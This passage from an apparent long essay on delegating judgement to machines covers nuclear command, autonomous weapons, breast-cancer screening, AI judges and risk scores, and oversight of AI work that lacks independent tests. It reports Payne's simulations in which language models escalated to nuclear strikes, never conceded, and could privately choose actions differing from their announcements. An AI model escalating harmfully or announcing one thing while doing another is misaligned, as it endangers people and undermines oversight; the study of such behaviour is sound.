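Some people would prefer AI companies not to look for such attacks. The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* cites a report that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using its models against encryption because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Vinod Vaikuntanathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, another CIRG member, disagrees. He argues in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that people can trust cryptography only if the best AI models have tried to break it. His argument is strongest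 for candidates like HAWK, which their designers can withdraw. It is weaker for RSA, which would take years to replace, because an attack could leak in the meantime. But even if one company stops looking for attacks, others can continue, including foreign intelligence agencies.

### Judging work that has no independent test

The consultants who planned the control of atomic energy in 1946 thought that inspectors had to be at least as inventive as anyone trying to evade them. The HAWK and lattice cases show an exception, since overseers do not need to match a system's ability if they can test its output independently. But this helps only with work that someone hands over for testing. An inspector searching for a secret project has no output to test and still has to guess where to look.

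For many other tasks, the output is available but there is no good test of it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, examined how well AI models judge research proposals on AI safety. Models had to choose between the proposals in each of 92 pairs, and the best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time. The estimate for humans was 77%. Guessing would average 50%, with a standard error of

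√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) ≈ 5 percentage points,

so the best model was only about two standard errors above chance. In November, Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, reported a rerun with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, in the same month that AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Better scores would not entirely solve the problem, because the only answer key is expert opinion. A future model that agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs because it assessed the proposals better than they did would get the same score as one that assessed them worse. In cryptography, a model that has surpassed the experts can prove it by recovering a secret key. With research proposals, funders could wait to see which projects succeeded, but this might take years, and they would never find out how the rejected proposals would have turned out.

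## Machines and the decision to use force

Governments have made more promises to keep machines out of decisions to kill than out of any other decision they might delegate to them. Most nuclear powers say that a person will always decide whether to launch their nuclear weapons. States have spent over a decade discussing weapons that choose their own targets, but have not agreed on any binding rules.

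### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Relations were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month.

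Petrov reported a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles rather than five. He also knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not detected anything. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alert.

Petrov had no power to launch missiles, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too, so people overstate his role when they say he alone prevented a nuclear war. He also said later that he had thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false. But he asked whether the reported attack made sense, which the warning system could not do.

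A modern AI model could probably produce the same argument about five missiles, so the case doesn't show that only a human could have made this judgement. The check helped because it did not share the faults of the system it was checking. A second AI trained on similar data might share the faults of the first.

### The Soviet "dead hand"

Soviet leaders also feared that a surprise attack would kill them before they could order retaliation. They built Perimeter, often called the "dead hand", which entered service in 1985. By most accounts, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. It would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and check whether it could still reach the military high command. If it detected explosions and got no reply, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could then send up rockets that would broadcast launch orders to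 the surviving missiles.

Rendall and colleagues cite this system as a precedent for automating launch decisions and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It is only a partial precedent, because the officers in the bunker still had a choice. Soviet planners considered a version without them but apparently never built it.

The dead hand may even have made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who was sure of being able to retaliate could wait to see whether a warning was false.

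*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) mentions experiments suggesting that nuclear threats may also be more credible when backed by automated systems, because people have less control over them. A government might therefore delegate the decision to a machine even if it thought the machine's judgement was poor.

### National promises and UN votes

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists similar statements from Britain, France, Russia, India and Pakistan. The Trump administration repeated the American promise in May 2026. The remaining nuclear-armed states are Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack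 endangers the country's command system, although this may not mean that a machine would order it.

The Pentagon says a human is "in the loop" if a weapon needs a person to select and authorise its targets. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon, which otherwise acts without approval. The national promises differ in scope. The American one includes "informing" the president's decisions, so it covers the advice he receives. India's representative told the UN in October 2026 only that humans should take the decision itself, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*.

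These promises are easy to make because few leaders want to give up their power to launch. But they would be very hard to verify, because inspectors would need access to a state's most secret systems to find out how much its officers relied on software. The Arms Control Association notes that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, although each had promised human control of its own weapons. The resolution is broader than most of those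 promises because it covers the systems that carry information and orders as well as the decision to launch.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

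Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested how the AI models GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google would behave in a nuclear crisis. In each game, two models led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at once. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

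Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21. In 20 of them, at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike, which is a limited strike on a military target. In 16, at least one side threatened the enemy's cities or went further. The results for each model count both sides of its game against itself:

| Model | Times played | Reached the level of a tactical strike | Threatened cities or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
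|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

The figures for tactical strikes probably overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. They count every choice at or above that level, and two of the higher options were only threats. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, so only Gemini chose one deliberately. But no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

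GPT-5.2 changed most between scenarios. It reached the level of a tactical strike in one of its six plays without a deadline and in all eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split this lopsided would have a probability of only

6 ÷ 2,002 ≈ 0.3%.

However, the scenarios with deadlines also described different and often graver threats. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

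The games provide little evidence about how often AI would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. The rules and some of the instructions rewarded escalation. One scenario told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation, which gave any model that believed it a good reason to attack. No people played the same games for comparison, and all three models are now out of date.

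Payne's crisis simulations show that a model's restraint in one setting may not carry over to another. A defence ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it very cautious, but real nuclear crises usually involve severe time pressure. Payne says nobody is proposing that language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects AI to play a growing part in assessing crises. Even a model that only advised a president could strongly influence what the president did.

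### The talks on autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person approving the strike. Many military drones don't qualify, because a remote pilot makes those decisions. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that some autonomous weapons don't use AI. Naval guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles have existed for decades. Landmines are an older and cruder example, since they kill whoever steps on them.

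States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. The treaty can restrict a weapon before any army has used it widely, as it did when members banned blinding lasers in 1995. But its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

On 5 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public. Earlier drafts would have banned weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as those that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and restricted the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they could operate. The experts left open whether their text should become a binding treaty.

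The members met in Geneva in November for a Review Conference, which had the power to start negotiations. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting them. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

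Early on 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should be binding. In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty was still possible. Secretary-General Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. Brazil's ambassador said diplomats "are very slow", according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

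Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, without the states that object. In October, 163 states backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. Campaigners against landmines took this route in the 1990s, after the same convention had produced only weak restrictions. Most of the world joined the treaty that followed, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face the same problem, since the states most likely to use these weapons would stay out and their neighbours would not want to be without them.

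These obstacles also arose in earlier arms control and do not depend on how capable AI is, while the ethical objections depend much more on AI's capability.

### Who is responsible for an unlawful killing

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the best-known objection in a 2007 article, *Killer Robots*. He starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and might, for example, have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

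Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could make such choices, and they could not predict everything it would learn. The officer who sent it did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would make no sense unless it could suffer. Sparrow concludes that nobody is responsible, so using such a weapon is wrong.

One reply is that the officer is responsible for taking the risk, just as the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible if it bites someone. This is convincing when a weapon is known to be unreliable, but less so as machines improve, because an officer who uses a weapon with an excellent record has not been reckless. Machines with better judgement would make unlawful killings rarer, but would also make it harder to blame anyone for those that still happened.

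How much this matters depends on what responsibility is for. If it is mainly a way to prevent future crimes, engineers may do that better by correcting the fault in every copy of the machine. If the victims' families are owed a person who must answer for the deaths, the objection remains even if the machines cause fewer deaths.

Sparrow himself compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to be fully responsible for them. International law deals with this by making it a crime to recruit young children. States could also make it a crime to deploy a weapon without adequate testing or limits. This would leave a gap in responsibility only when an officer had followed all the rules, and many people accept that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody deserves punishment. But Sparrow's case is harder than an ordinary accident because the machine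 chose to kill those soldiers.

### Whether a machine can respect the people it kills

Another objection applies even when the target is lawful and the machine makes no mistake. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, argued in 2013 that a person should at least consider whether someone else must die. On this view, a machine treats its victim as an object to remove because it cannot understand what a life is worth, and the victim cannot appeal to anyone's mercy.

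Existing weapons make this argument harder to accept. An artillery crew may kill people many miles away without seeing them or knowing how many there are. Defenders of the argument can reply that someone at least decided to fire at that place. But an officer also decides to launch an autonomous weapon, and may know more about its likely targets than the artillery crew does about theirs.

The argument also offers little to people who would survive if machines made fewer mistakes. A civilian might reasonably prefer a lower chance of being killed to the assurance that a human would make the decision.

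Heyns objects that machines do not understand the value of a life, so greater accuracy would not answer his objection. It would weaken only if machines came to understand that value, and nobody knows how to test for that. The objection helps explain why the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people but only restrict others, such as those that shoot down missiles.

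### Arkin's case for lawful machines

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has clearly identified a target. It also feels no fear or desire for revenge. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check every planned attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them.

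Arkin compares robots with real soldiers, who often fall short of the law. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians. People also make mistakes under stress. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack. Petrov's case, five years earlier, was the opposite, because he corrected a machine's mistake.

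The laws of war require an attacker to recognise a legitimate target and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the attack's military advantage. No formula exists for weighing that harm against the advantage, which is a strong objection to the simple rules Arkin had in mind in 2009. The objection is weaker against current AI models, which can discuss such judgements in detail, though this does not guarantee that they would decide well. As with research proposals on AI safety, there is also no set of correct answers for testing whether a machine has become better at these judgements than an experienced officer.

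Payne's results give mixed support to Arkin's idea that machines' lack of emotion might prevent massacres. GPT-5.2 tried to limit its nuclear strikes to military targets even when it was about to lose, which is the kind of restraint Arkin hopes for. But Payne also suggests that fear helped Kennedy and Khrushchev avoid war in 1962, and that models may use nuclear weapons more readily because they don't feel it.

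Other risks could remain even if the average machine behaved better than the average soldier. A soldier's bad judgement affects one place, but a software fault could cause thousands of weapons to make the same error. An enemy who learned what fooled one weapon could also use the trick against the rest.

Greater reliability could even increase the danger to civilians, because a dictator who no longer needed soldiers could remove the rules that would stop machines from firing on civilians. Arkin's argument therefore applies mainly to states that want to obey the law.

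### When there is no time to decide

A promise of human control means little if the person in charge has no time to think. A missile fired from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine could take less than half as long. Because officers must first confirm the warning and orders take time to send, a president might have less than ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

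AI could give leaders more time to decide by confirming or dismissing a warning sooner. But Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, fears that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgement. He also expects software to give commanders a list of options that omits more creative ways to end a crisis. Leaders under pressure may then trust the software over their own judgement, a tendency called automation bias that also affects doctors and judges. The software could then largely determine the decision, even though the president would still formally make it.

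A similar problem arises on the battlefield when machines propose targets faster than people can assess them. If a system suggests 100 targets an hour and one officer must approve each of them, the officer has

3,600 ÷ 100 = 36 seconds

for each decision. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that some officers had spent only about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system had picked out in Gaza. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists, and said that its analysts checked targets independently. If the report is right, those officers were in the loop by the Pentagon's definition, since nobody attacked without their approval.

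Armies can partly solve this problem by assigning more officers or setting a minimum time for each decision. In the example above, ten officers would have six minutes for each target. But this would give up some of the speed that made the system attractive, and an army that feared losing might drop the rule. It also wouldn't work for defence against incoming missiles, where a delay of a few seconds could be fatal.

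Nuclear powers can slow down more easily. Kimball proposes automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. He also wants governments to abandon plans that call for prompt retaliation. A state with missiles on submarines can often wait, because an enemy would struggle to destroy them all in a first strike. Its leaders could spend hours finding out whether an attack was real. They could adopt a policy of waiting without first inspecting a rival's software.

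## Machine judgement in breast screening and in court

Doctors and judges usually have longer to think than a president facing a missile warning, so the argument for delegating some of their judgement to machines depends more on quality and cost than on speed. A biopsy can usually show whether a doctor was right to suspect breast cancer, but people can agree on all the facts of a court case and still disagree about the right decision.

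### The Swedish screening trial

Screening programmes X-ray the breasts of healthy women to find cancers early. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each examination in case one misses something, but breast radiologists are in short supply. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could help find cancers and decide which examinations needed a second reader.

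Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-western Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations expected at each score. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas on the images from examinations that scored 8 or more.

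*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the radiologists' workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reported the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a screening had found nothing and before the next one was due.

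| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists therefore did 44% fewer readings. Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was

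338 ÷ (338 + 82) ≈ 80.5%

with AI and 262 ÷ (262 + 93) ≈ 73.8% without it. The rate of false alarms was almost the same in both groups.

The fall in interval cancers is less certain. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers aimed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and they did.

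Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have produced about the same number of cancers in each group, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Standard screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers at the next round. Others might never have caused harm, in which case treating them did more harm than good. Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance by reporting that most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The published results do not include deaths, so nobody knows how many lives the software saved.

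### What refusing to delegate would cost

If a country screened a million women and got MASAI's results, AI would help it find about 1,400 more cancers in one round with slightly more than half the reading. Earlier treatment would probably save some of those women. A health minister who insisted on two human readers as a matter of principle would delay their diagnoses. Officials are likely to give too little weight to this harm because nobody would know who these women were, while a woman whose cancer the software had missed could appear on television.

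This is a strong argument, but MASAI supports only a limited kind of delegation. A radiologist still read every examination and decided whether to call the woman back. The researchers used AI to choose which women's examinations would get a second reader, and about nine in ten did not. In an earlier Swedish study, AI alone did about as well as two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*. Radiologists also read all the images in that study, so it didn't test what would happen if they stopped.

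The history of screening also shows the risk of delegating without a trial. American clinics widely adopted an older generation of detection software after regulators approved it in 1998, but a 2015 study of more than 600,000 mammograms found that it had not made radiologists more accurate. Waiting for trials also has a drawback, since software can change a great deal before they finish. MASAI took nearly five years from its first participant to its final results.

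### Whether a person improves on the machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, a human and an AI together did better than the human alone but worse than the better of the two alone. This contradicts the common assumption that the combination will do better than either.

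Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers generative AI and almost entirely different experiments. They measure each effect as

*g* = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ standard deviation,

with a small correction for sample size. People with AI beat people without it by 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people working alone. But against the better of the human and the AI, the combination scored −0.35, which puts the average combination ahead of only about 36% of the scores it was competing with.

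That comparison is somewhat unfair to the combination, because the researchers identify the better performer after seeing the results, while a hospital has to choose beforehand. Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects include a score for AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human authors checked just 30 papers at each stage.

Trials with doctors have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one from 2024, in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did very well by itself. In a 2026 trial, doctors made better diagnoses with AI, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but they still did not clearly beat AI alone. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a randomised study in which 101 American physicians scored higher on consultation cases when they could use GPT-5.4,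 although some never used it.

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and machines each did a different part of the task, as in MASAI, where software sorted the examinations and radiologists judged them. Feedback may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies behind the 2024 results. When people received explanations from the AI and learned whether it had been right, the combination tended to outperform both the human and the AI alone. When they received explanations without this feedback, the combination tended to do worse. Radiologists can get such feedback from biopsies, but judges have no equivalent for much of their work.

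### A war-crimes appeal before judges and GPT-4o

The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide a simulated appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They randomly varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic, which had no legal relevance, and whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction or counted against it.

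Law professors predicted that the earlier ruling would matter more than the defendant's character. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) found that the ruling had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45%. The judges' written reasons discussed law and policy but not the defendant's character. The sample of 31 judges was small, but *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) also found little sign that precedent mattered among 299 judges from seven countries.

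In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. It followed precedent and was not affected by sympathy. American law students had done the same when researchers gave them the case. Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like the judges, for instance by asking it to predict a panel's ruling or telling it to consider sympathy. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

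A second experiment involved a car accident and a dispute over which jurisdiction's law applied. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters – Less Than We Thought*, had tested the same case on 61 federal judges and found at best weak evidence that the law affected their decisions. This time sympathy made no detectable difference either. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while some of the judges got the law or the facts wrong.

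### Whether stricter judging is better judging

Eric Posner doubts that the models' strictness is a strength. In a lecture in April 2026, he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Experienced judges may have learned to recognize when a rule will produce an unjust result, which the law students have not had time to learn.

The war-crimes experiment is poor evidence for this view. The judges were responding to the defendant's personality and background, and nothing suggests that following precedent would have been unjust. If they thought sympathy was a good reason to overturn a conviction, they could have written that down. Anyone who wanted a machine to copy them would have to instruct it to favour likeable defendants in war-crimes cases, and no legislature would pass such a rule.

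A better example for Posner's side is an 1889 case in which New York's highest court had to decide whether a young man could inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned. The state's law on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him profit from his crime. Most people would probably agree with the court, whereas a judge who applied the law very strictly would have given him the money. Two of the seven judges dissented, arguing that only the legislature could add an exception. Researchers could give AI models many cases like this one, but to mark the answers they would first have to side with either the majority or the dissenters.

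GPT-4o is also an old model, and other AI models need not behave the same way. A developer could train one to depart from rules more often. Someone would have to decide how often and for whose benefit, and if a software company did so, litigants would have good reason to question its authority.

### Risk scores and the Loomis case

Judges make some predictions that people can partly check. When deciding on bail, for example, American judges often estimate whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime. Researchers have used statistics to help with such predictions since at least 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 factors to estimate who would break parole.

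*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites a 2017 study that calculated that a machine-learning model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. If that is right, leaving jail decisions entirely to humans means many people are jailed unnecessarily. But the figures come from simulations, and nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

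The risk scores that courts use are only moderately accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six American pretrial tools. Given one defendant who goes on to offend or miss court and one who does not, the tools score the first higher between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a perfect estimate could not settle whether a 20% risk of reoffending justifies locking someone up, because that is a question of values.

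The best-known legal challenge to these tools came from Eric Loomis, whom police in Wisconsin arrested in 2013 over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, rated him high risk, and the judge cited the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company behind COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score without being able to examine it.

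In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It allowed judges to consider risk scores but not to rely on them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The court also required reports containing the scores to carry warnings, including that the scores describe groups rather than individuals and might overstate the risk posed by minority offenders. The sentencing judge had said the sentence would have been the same without the score.

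The ruling is hard to enforce. A judge who reads the warning still does not know how far to discount a score, and nobody can work out how many months of a six-year sentence came from COMPAS. However, the secrecy had little to do with advanced AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS found something close to a simple weighted sum. Loomis could have understood the method if the company had disclosed it, and a legislature could require disclosure.

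### The European right to a human decision

A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, a person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

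The word "solely" seemed to leave a loophole, since a company could have an employee approve whatever the computer recommended. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only provided a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

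The Wisconsin court relied on judges to limit a score's influence, whereas the European court asked what had actually determined the outcome. The European test is more realistic, but it requires finding out how much a lender or official depended on the score. In 2025 the same court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that giving them a formula is not enough.

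The right guarantees a human decision, which may be worse than the automated one. For example, a lender's employee may judge an applicant less accurately if they have less information than the scoring program uses. Human review is useful mainly when the reviewer has information the program lacked, enough time to consider it, and the authority to change the result.

### What a person is owed besides a correct outcome

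Women can decline a mammogram, and 172 of those screened at the Swedish sites chose not to join the MASAI trial, but a convicted defendant cannot decline a prison sentence. Because courts use force against people who have not agreed to it, they owe those people more than an accurate verdict. If a machine printed only "guilty" or "not guilty" and was always right, a prisoner would still never learn which evidence had mattered, and nobody could check that the machine was always right.

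Judges owe reasons for their decisions. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* argues that a machine reaching the same verdict as a human judge would rely on statistical correlations and would therefore lack a proper rationale. Posner makes the related point that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. The judges Spamann and Klöhn studied had the same fault, because they wrote about the law but apparently decided on sympathy. Researchers can at least find out what affects a model by running it a thousand times with one fact changed, which they could not do with a judge. Written reasons are useful even when they are not the real cause of a decision, since a higher court can check them and later litigants can demand the same treatment. An AI judge could provide such reasons.

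A hearing lets people supply facts that nobody has recorded, such as evidence of remorse. It also lets tiredness or a defendant's manner influence the judge. Many people want a hearing even if it will not improve their chances, because they want someone to listen before punishing them. Making a machine more accurate would not answer the philosophical question of whether it is listening in that sense when it takes account of testimony.

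Delay can make a hearing worthless, and AI might help courts give people the timely hearings they are owed. Pakistan has 2.26 million pending cases and fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report a randomised trial with 1,559 trial judges, some of whom received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in using it. They estimate that a district with a typical share of these judges resolved 6.3% more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly, which is mildly encouraging, but people may also appeal less because decisions are better written. The judges still made the decisions and used the assistant mostly for research and drafting.

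Appeals depend on an independent second opinion, but a second AI may share the first one's faults, as it might with missile warnings. Human judges often disagree, which is unfair to some litigants but also alerts higher courts to errors. If one model decided every case, a misreading of the law could affect thousands of people without producing conflicting rulings to reveal it.

People are also owed someone who must answer for the decision, as the families of people killed in war may be. Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen object even to using language models to find the "ordinary meaning" of a law, because it cuts short the discretion judges are supposed to exercise (Berkman Klein Center's *Against AI Jurisprudence*, 2025). Posner makes a similar point about evenly balanced cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

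These objections are weaker when people freely choose a machine. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform for settling private disputes more cheaply. Two companies can reasonably agree to use such a service, but a customer who accepts it in the small print of a phone contract has hardly chosen it.

### How advice becomes a decision

Courts have so far shown little over-reliance on risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that judges often override them, and that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges' use of newer AI is also limited. In LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI* (2026), 61.6% of the 112 judges who responded used at least one AI tool, but only 5.4% used one daily.

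The evidence from medicine is stronger. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and showing them how the AI had reached its conclusions did not remove the effect. MASAI had a partial safeguard. Radiologists were supposed to read each image before displaying the program's marks, but they could see its risk score from the start. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they were told to call the woman back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. This was close to letting the program decide, although the researchers did it openly and measured the results.

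Over-reliance on a machine is hard to detect from how often people agree with it. If a program is right in 95% of cases, a reviewer who approves everything agrees with it 100% of the time, while one who catches half its errors and makes no new ones agrees 97.5% of the time. A manager could easily miss the difference, so it is better to add cases with known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. Screening programmes can do this with old images from women whose diagnosis is now certain. A court could test whether judges notice an invented precedent, but not whether they would notice a sentence that was slightly too harsh.

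Reviewers may also get worse at the job. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses a Polish study of doctors who had begun using AI routinely to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, they found a growth 28.4% of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the fall.

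Loss of skill matters most when the machine fails. Software failures left 342 women in MASAI's AI group without an AI analysis, so they received standard care. The hospitals could provide this easily because they still had enough radiologists for double reading. If a country cut its staff to match the lower workload and its software then failed nationwide, the remaining radiologists would need to do about 80% more readings, and some might be out of practice.

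Aviation has faced this problem for decades. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it feared that constant use of automation was weakening their skills. Hospitals could similarly have radiologists read some examinations without AI. Patients might object if those readings were less accurate, though a second radiologist or a later check by the software would reduce the risk of error.

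Judges learn partly by drafting decisions and finding that an argument they liked does not work on paper. If AI writes the drafts, new judges may get less of this practice, even though they will later have to recognise bad drafts. Radiologists who are losing their skill can find out from the cancers they miss, but a judge who lacks skill might never find out, because only other judges could point it out, and they may have learned the job in the same way.

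## Whether a wiser machine should govern

In November 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever let superintelligent machines make society's decisions. A machine that governed would decide what the laws were as well as apply them, whereas a court that consults a risk score still applies laws that people wrote.

### The dispute of November 2026

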